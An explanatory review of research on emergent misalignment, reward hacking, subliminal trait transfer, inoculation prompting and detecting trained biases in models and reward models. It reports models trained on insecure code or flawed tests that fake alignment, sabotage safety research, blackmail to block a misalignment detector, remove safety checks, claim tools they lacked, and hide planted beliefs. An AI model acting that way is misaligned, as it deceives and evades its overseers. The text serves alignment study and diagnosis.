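*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that help narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become hostile. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone therefore did not produce the effect; it also mattered whether providing the code betrayed the person who asked.

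The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the original researchers selected after seeing the results, compared with 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They suggest that training drew on something the model already contained, because a reward carries far less information than 6,000 written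 answers.

Other replications found limits to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then tested whether the two versions differed significantly. GPT-4o showed the effect. Only two of the open models showed it with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it with only one seed.

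That size threshold may apply only to insecure code. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after other narrow training. The type of data also matters in other ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Both the highest-voted and the lowest-voted answers made the models more misaligned, the lowest-voted more so. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data, it gave misaligned answers only once it had also become somewhat incoherent, which they think is a different effect.

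### Rewarding a model for cheating on tests

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but a model can learn to cheat on tests without anyone intending it, a behavior called *reward hacking*. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to exploit flawed coding tests during reinforcement learning also began to fake agreement with their developers' aims, sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals.

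In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated this with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected answers directly. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

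The researchers then scored the models on ten measures of misbehaviour that did not involve programming tests. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In another, it can use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. The overall score rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did.

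Wang and colleagues had found a milder result in another version of o3-mini, which learned to cheat on around 80% of programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main set of questions, but it more often answered as if it had used tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks to make a system run faster. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, any of which may explain the difference.

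### Why a narrow lesson becomes a broad one

The leading explanation is that the model learns what kind of character would give such answers. Its original training text contains villains, cynics and cheats as well as helpful experts. A villain is more likely to write code with a concealed security hole, so training on such code can lower the model's error by making it more villainous in general, and it then also shows a villain's other behaviour.

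A calculation with invented numbers shows how little evidence this might take. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% chance of playing a malicious assistant, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely as an honest one to supply insecure code without a warning each time. If the model followed Bayes' rule, ten examples would multiply the odds of malice by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 51%. If the users had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the chance would stay at 0.1%. Neural networks do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation matches the results of the two control experiments.

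Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after training on bad advice, and then strengthened or weakened them. Of the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment, the most powerful responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some of the retrained reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

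The finding extends beyond OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A single persona is too simple an explanation, though. Several of the ten features in GPT-4o concerned sarcasm or satire, and different features led to different kinds of bad behaviour. Some triggers are also hard to connect with villainy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

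Another explanation is that further training erodes the good behaviour that post-training had added. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, which fits this explanation. But when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion also cannot easily explain why the same amount of training on secure code did much less harm.

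Neither explanation accounts for why the model doesn't learn to be malicious only in code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite research in which the general solution was easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. They tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by varying how fast the model learned at each stage, but failed. Whatever the schedule, misalignment mostly increased as the model fitted its training data better.

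The meaning that a model attaches to a behaviour seems hard to change in advance. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. When the documents instead linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it, the cheating models did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more reliably than override an old one.

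### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which the training data has no visible connection with the attribute that spreads, whereas Betley and colleagues' insecure code had some connection with malice. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

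This transfer of attributes happens only when teacher and student start from the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount a. For a given input, their outputs differ by about J·a, where J is the sensitivity of each output to each weight. One step of training the student to copy the teacher changes the student's weights by η·Jᵀ(J·a), where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with a is η·|J·a|², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights and whatever attributes come with them. If the student started from unrelated weights, a would not be small and the argument would fail.

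In most of these experiments, the teacher's preference came from its prompt, and its weights were unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the prompt acts much like a fixed adjustment to the teacher's internal activity and that the student learns a similar adjustment.

Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal depends on the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different digits, and that leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect. Similarly, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that, in data from a teacher with a preference for owls, five tokens per sequence carried about 67% of the difference between teachers with and without that preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the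 signal.

The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in a small Qwen model. Researchers often train open models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose *rank* limits how complex a change it can make. The preference passed on best at intermediate ranks, and it did not pass on at all when Nief and colleagues trained every weight. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. This is how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, at the rank that worked best for each training prompt:

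| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's ("You are Qwen…") | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT's ("You are ChatGPT…") | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The model's rate before training was 8.9%. A tester who used a prompt other than the training prompt would have seen little or nothing.

LoRA may not be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through the company's paid service. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI does not disclose how this service works, while *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as training all the weights. If that description is right, the effect can occur in some models even when all the weights are trained.

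### What limits the spread, and what only hides it

Filtering works when the unwanted attribute is visible. OpenAI could search its data for goblins, but the lists of numbers passed a strict filter and still transmitted a preference for owls. Developers can prevent this kind of transfer by not training a model on the outputs of another model built from the same base model, though this rules out a cheap and common source of examples.

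Stopping training early can also help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and found that it had usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned elsewhere. In five of the seven cases where the effect appeared, they could stop training when the model had at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. A developer would have to test each saved version for misalignment to know when to stop.

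Clean data is a more common remedy. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. A similar result may be partly an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a few dozen examples of safe financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared.

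Clean data can also confine the misalignment to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested the models on general questions. In one test they added a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples:

| Model and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python-string prompt |
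|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes behaved in the same way. It gave no harmful answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on clean conversations after the insecure code was more effective. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 0.4% of the time, even with the Python-string prompt.

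*Inoculation prompting* takes the opposite approach and asks for the unwanted attribute during training. Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model still answered in capitals, but in English, once they removed the instruction. They suggest that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In the earlier calculation, this means the examples no longer favour either kind of assistant.

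The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the training prompts included the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes were much less misaligned than without it, but still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such effect. This may be why the Nerdy prompt did not keep the goblins from spreading. It asked for playfulness, which would have accounted for playful answers, but did not mention creatures.

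A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, tested the method on a reward that favoured answers both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did under ordinary training but gained almost none of the brevity. The method also worked in Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking experiment, where inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

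Inoculation can also leave the attribute in place until a cue brings it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without the instruction had claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the instruction again. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" revived the persona in some of them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts best revive a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced.

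Training that resembles real reinforcement learning reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to lie about trivia using answers it had written itself, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. It gave none under prompts that were only similar to the original.

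Developers can also look inside the model instead of relying on its answers. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment questions. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate even when it is unsuitable, and then trained it to hide these beliefs. *Diff Mining* (2026) took a related approach to this model, identifying the words that training had made more likely. These still included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that featured in another of the beliefs) and "AI", the theme that all 52 had in common.

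## How to tell a harmless default from a trained bias

*Diff Mining* looks for anything that training has changed. A developer more often starts with one attribute that looks odd. Suppose the web shop's developer asks a coding assistant 100 times, each in a new conversation, for code that emails password-reset links to customers. Of the 100 answers, 80 use the same email company, Vendor A. The code works every time, so no single answer looks wrong.

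Four comparisons can help to find out where the 80% came from. Each possible source predicts a different pattern in how often the answers use Vendor A:

| Source of the preference | Same assistant, asked again | Other companies' assistants | The base model | The assistant retrained without the suspect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit in the training text | 80% | Similar | Similar | Similar |
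| An accident of one training run | 80% | Could be anything | Similar only if the accident happened that early | May change, but a new seed alone could also change it |
| A reward that favours Vendor A | 80% | Lower, unless their rewards favour it too | Lower | Lower |

### Asking the same assistant again

Resampling can measure a generator's preference for one vendor but can't identify its cause, because the preferred vendor appears in about 80% of answers whatever the cause. If 80 of 100 answers name that vendor, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which rules out an even choice among five vendors (20% each). Resampling also shows that a selector has some choice, because eight drafts would include at least one other vendor 83% of the time.

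These figures hold only for one wording of the request. When Catal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Mini to complete a partly written program instead of writing one from a description, its excess use of its affiliated companies' services rose from 1.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They collected five answers to each prompt and grouped them by prompt when calculating margins of error, because answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general.

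Rare values take far more samples to detect. By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a flaw that occurs in 1% of outputs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 samples (n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99)).

| Rate of the flaw | Chance of seeing it in 8 outputs | Chance of seeing it in 100 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 63% | 299 |
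| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

It takes roughly 3/p outputs to have about a 95% chance of seeing a flaw with rate p at least once. If 300 outputs don't contain the flaw, its rate is probably below 1%, but not necessarily zero. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two assistants requires about 300 answers from each if their rates are 80% and 70%, and about 2,300 from each if their rates are 2% and 1%.

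A person or a program must also check every output for the attribute. Catal and colleagues identified vendors by searching the code for keywords, then labelled 400 outputs by hand to test the search. The search matched 99.25% of their labels, but only after they had used the same 400 outputs to improve it, so its accuracy on new code may be lower.

### Comparing separately trained assistants

If assistants from unrelated companies use Vendor A in 61% of their answers, this assistant, at 80%, has an excess of 19 points. Catal and colleagues found an excess of about that size for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest among the models when they wrote single programs. An excess means that this assistant differs from the others, but the cause could be the data, a reward or an accident of training. Catal and colleagues add that comparing against unaffiliated models cannot fully correct for a vendor's popularity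 or documentation.

The excess can also depend on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services less often than the unaffiliated models when it wrote single programs, but 16.3 points more often when it worked as an agent.

If the other assistants also use Vendor A about 80% of the time, this assistant doesn't favor it more than they do, but its choice may still be biased. Models that learn from the same public code, or from raters with the same tastes, can share a bias. Zhang and colleagues found that the seven models they tested used Google's services in more than 78.7% of their speech recognition programs.

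### Comparing the model before and after post-training

Suppose the base model uses Vendor A in 40% of its answers, and post-training raises the odds from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of six. In the ideal solution, answers with Vendor A must then score λ · ln 6 higher than the others, which is 0.18 when λ is 0.1.

This shows roughly how large a reward would explain the change, but not whether a reward caused it. Post-training also includes example answers, and if many of them used Vendor A, the model would have learned to imitate them. Copies of the model saved after each stage would show when the change happened, but outsiders seldom have them for commercial models.

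A base model continues text and does not reliably answer requests, so the researcher has to rewrite the request as the beginning of a document, and the wording may affect the comparison. The researcher must also sample both models at the same temperature, because a lower temperature alone makes the most common choice more common.

If the base model also uses Vendor A 80% of the time, post-training probably did not create the preference, though one reward could have raised the share and another lowered it by the same amount.

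### Removing one reward and retraining

Only retraining changes the suspected cause directly. The company trains the model again with the same data and settings but without one of the rewards. If the share of answers that include Vendor A falls from 80% to 45%, that reward probably raised it.

One retrained model is weak evidence, because a new seed could also change the share. If the share varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between one run with the reward and one without it has a standard deviation of about 14 points. A fall of 35 points would be convincing, but chance could easily produce a fall of 15. Averaging five runs of each kind reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 6 points, but requires training five times as many models.

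Removing one reward can also understate its effect. If two rewards each multiply the odds of Vendor A by six, together they raise its share from 40% to 96%, but removing either one lowers it only to 80%. Changing several things at once makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI both removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, so it could not tell from a later fall in goblins which change had worked.

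A preference learned from a reward may still be a good one. If Vendor A has the clearest documentation, the model may write working code for it more often, and training on tests would then favour Vendor A for a reason the developer would endorse.

### Reading the reward directly

A company that has the reward model can test it for this bias without retraining the generator. It can take 100 answers that use Vendor A, replace the vendor with a rival, change nothing else, and compare the scores. An average gap of 0.18 in Vendor A's favor would be enough to explain the rise from 40% to 80% at λ = 0.1.

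*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test for attributes that nobody had named in advance. A language model compares a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference. The method then adds each behaviour to the low-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the high-scoring one, which should lower it. Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests, compared with 38% to 48% for smaller models trained on the results of such tests. Some of the failures may have come from imperfect rewriting, but plausible explanations of a score are evidently often wrong.

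Researchers can also study the human comparisons that the reward model learns from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven sets of comparisons. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the difference between each pair of answers into 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept the descriptions that correctly predicted which answer had more of the feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held fixed.

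In Chatbot Arena votes, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points, so the earlier example of vanishing caveats is realistic.

Movva and colleagues found that the features gave about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. Some raters explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 features helpful. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a different preference dataset in a similar way and also found effects of length, formatting and refusal wording, without specifying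 them in advance.

These results are correlations, and Movva and colleagues left out coding questions, so their analysis would not have found a preference for a vendor in code. The method also cannot detect a preference about an attribute that never differs within a pair. If both answers always use Vendor A, the ratings cannot show whether raters prefer it.

Another approach is to look for a reward model's extreme scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk et al., 2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, one gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the other to "freedom".

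The researchers compared the models' rankings with one based on 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that ranks things, people and concepts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' average agreement was 0.29 with the visitors and 0.55 with one another. The visitors were volunteers and saw pictures, so their ranking is only a rough standard. Still, it is troubling that the visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that names of minority groups often appeared in answers that raters had rejected as harmful. A reward model could then unintentionally score the names themselves lower.

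A reward model can also inherit bias from the language model it is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical comparisons with identical settings. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. Countering it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap with a third family of models, Qwen. A reward model could therefore favour Vendor A because of the text its language model was pretrained on, even if no rater favoured that vendor.

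Comparing two versions of a model does not require access to the reward. *Diff Mining* runs both versions on ordinary web text, records which words the newer version makes more likely at each position, and finds the ones that come up most often. On the model with 52 planted biases, this found words related to about a third of them in a single pass. Some human teams had failed to uncover the biases after tens of hours. But the method needs both versions' raw scores for every possible next word, and accidental changes may be harder to find than planted ones.

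*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that asking a language model to describe the differences between two models worked about as well as using a sparse autoencoder. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour linked to recognising tests emerged during training. The same paper suggests that this kind of comparison could have exposed the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update before release, though nobody has tested this.

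### When a default is harmless

The developer can reasonably ignore which vendor the generator proposes if the starting model chose vendors well, the reward is unrelated to the choice of vendor, the training pressure was limited, and repeating the choice for many users does no harm. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

A base model imitates its training text, which may be out of date. If Vendor A dominated public code five years ago and has since tripled its prices, the assistant will recommend an expensive service even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

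It is harder to tell whether an attribute is unrelated to the reward. Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points in the Community Alignment comparisons. Most of the raters were politically left or centre, and the examples suggested that they disliked such answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these choices might still penalise sustainability where it is relevant, such as in advice on insulating a house. Agreement with the user comes much closer to being unrelated to the reward in this data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 16.5% of the English-language comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%.

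Limiting optimization pressure matters because the random seed used to train a reward model can accidentally give Vendor A a reward advantage. An advantage of 0.02 raises Vendor A's share of proposals from 40% to 45% when the KL penalty weight λ is 0.1, but to 83% when λ is 0.01. A quantilizer would cap this increase.

Finally, a choice that suits each user can be bad for all of them together. If a million shops each ask an assistant for email code and 800,000 get Vendor A, one outage at Vendor A stops password resets at all 800,000. The same repetition is harmless for variable names. Repetition can also cause trouble within one project. In the experiments by Catal and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 Plus chose a service from its maker, Alibaba, for the first file in only 4.5% of projects. In those projects, 77.8% of the later files that didn't need Alibaba used it too.

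### What the remedies change in turn

The most direct remedy is to add the attribute to the objective. At λ = 0.1, subtracting 0.18 from the reward of every answer that uses Vendor A would undo the rise from 40% to 80%. But the penalty would also apply when Vendor A is the best choice or the shop already has an account there. The generator could avoid the penalty by leaving the vendor's name blank, which would give the developer unfinished code.

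Correcting the reward has worked in some tests. In Chatbot Arena, voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Movva et al. reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and retrained a small reward model. The model's accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other scores did not change measurably. Reversing votes could still teach a model to refuse harmless requests if some of the original votes were right. He et al. instead rewrote rejected answers to include a superficial feature that the reward model rewarded, then trained it to keep scoring those answers lower. This made the model harder to exploit and largely preserved its general ability.

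These corrections depend on someone finding the attribute. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that edits a reward model without retraining it. The method chooses the corrections that matter for each new dataset, since a model may depend heavily on length in one and hardly at all in another. But it chooses from a predefined list of attributes, so with a list that covered only length and confidence, it would not correct a preference for an email company.

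Mixing generators from different companies doesn't require such a list. If one generator uses Vendor A 80% of the time and three others use it 20% of the time, an even mix uses it 35% of the time. But the developer choosing among the drafts can undo this without noticing. If the first generator also writes the tidiest code and the developer picks its draft 70% of the time, the share rises to 62%. Mixing may also vary the wrong attributes. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose raters had the same instructions. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In the other, they came from a single model asked for four answers with "diverse values", and they differed more in what they recommended.

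This suggests asking for variation in the attribute itself, for example by requesting four versions that each use a different email company. Mentioning the alternatives is less reliable. When Catal and colleagues showed agents documentation for several vendors, the excess fell from 51.0 to 10.6 points for Amazon's Nova Pro but rose from 13.1 to 19.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Forced variety does harm when the options are not equally good. If Vendor A is best for 80% of shops and the developer cannot judge vendors, choosing at random among four different vendors gives most of those shops a worse service than the default would have. Variety can also distort later training. The prompt for the Community Alignment answers asked for diverse values, which probably explains why some answers brought up sustainability where it did not belong. The raters marked those answers down, and a reward model trained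 on their choices could learn to score answers lower for mentioning the subject.
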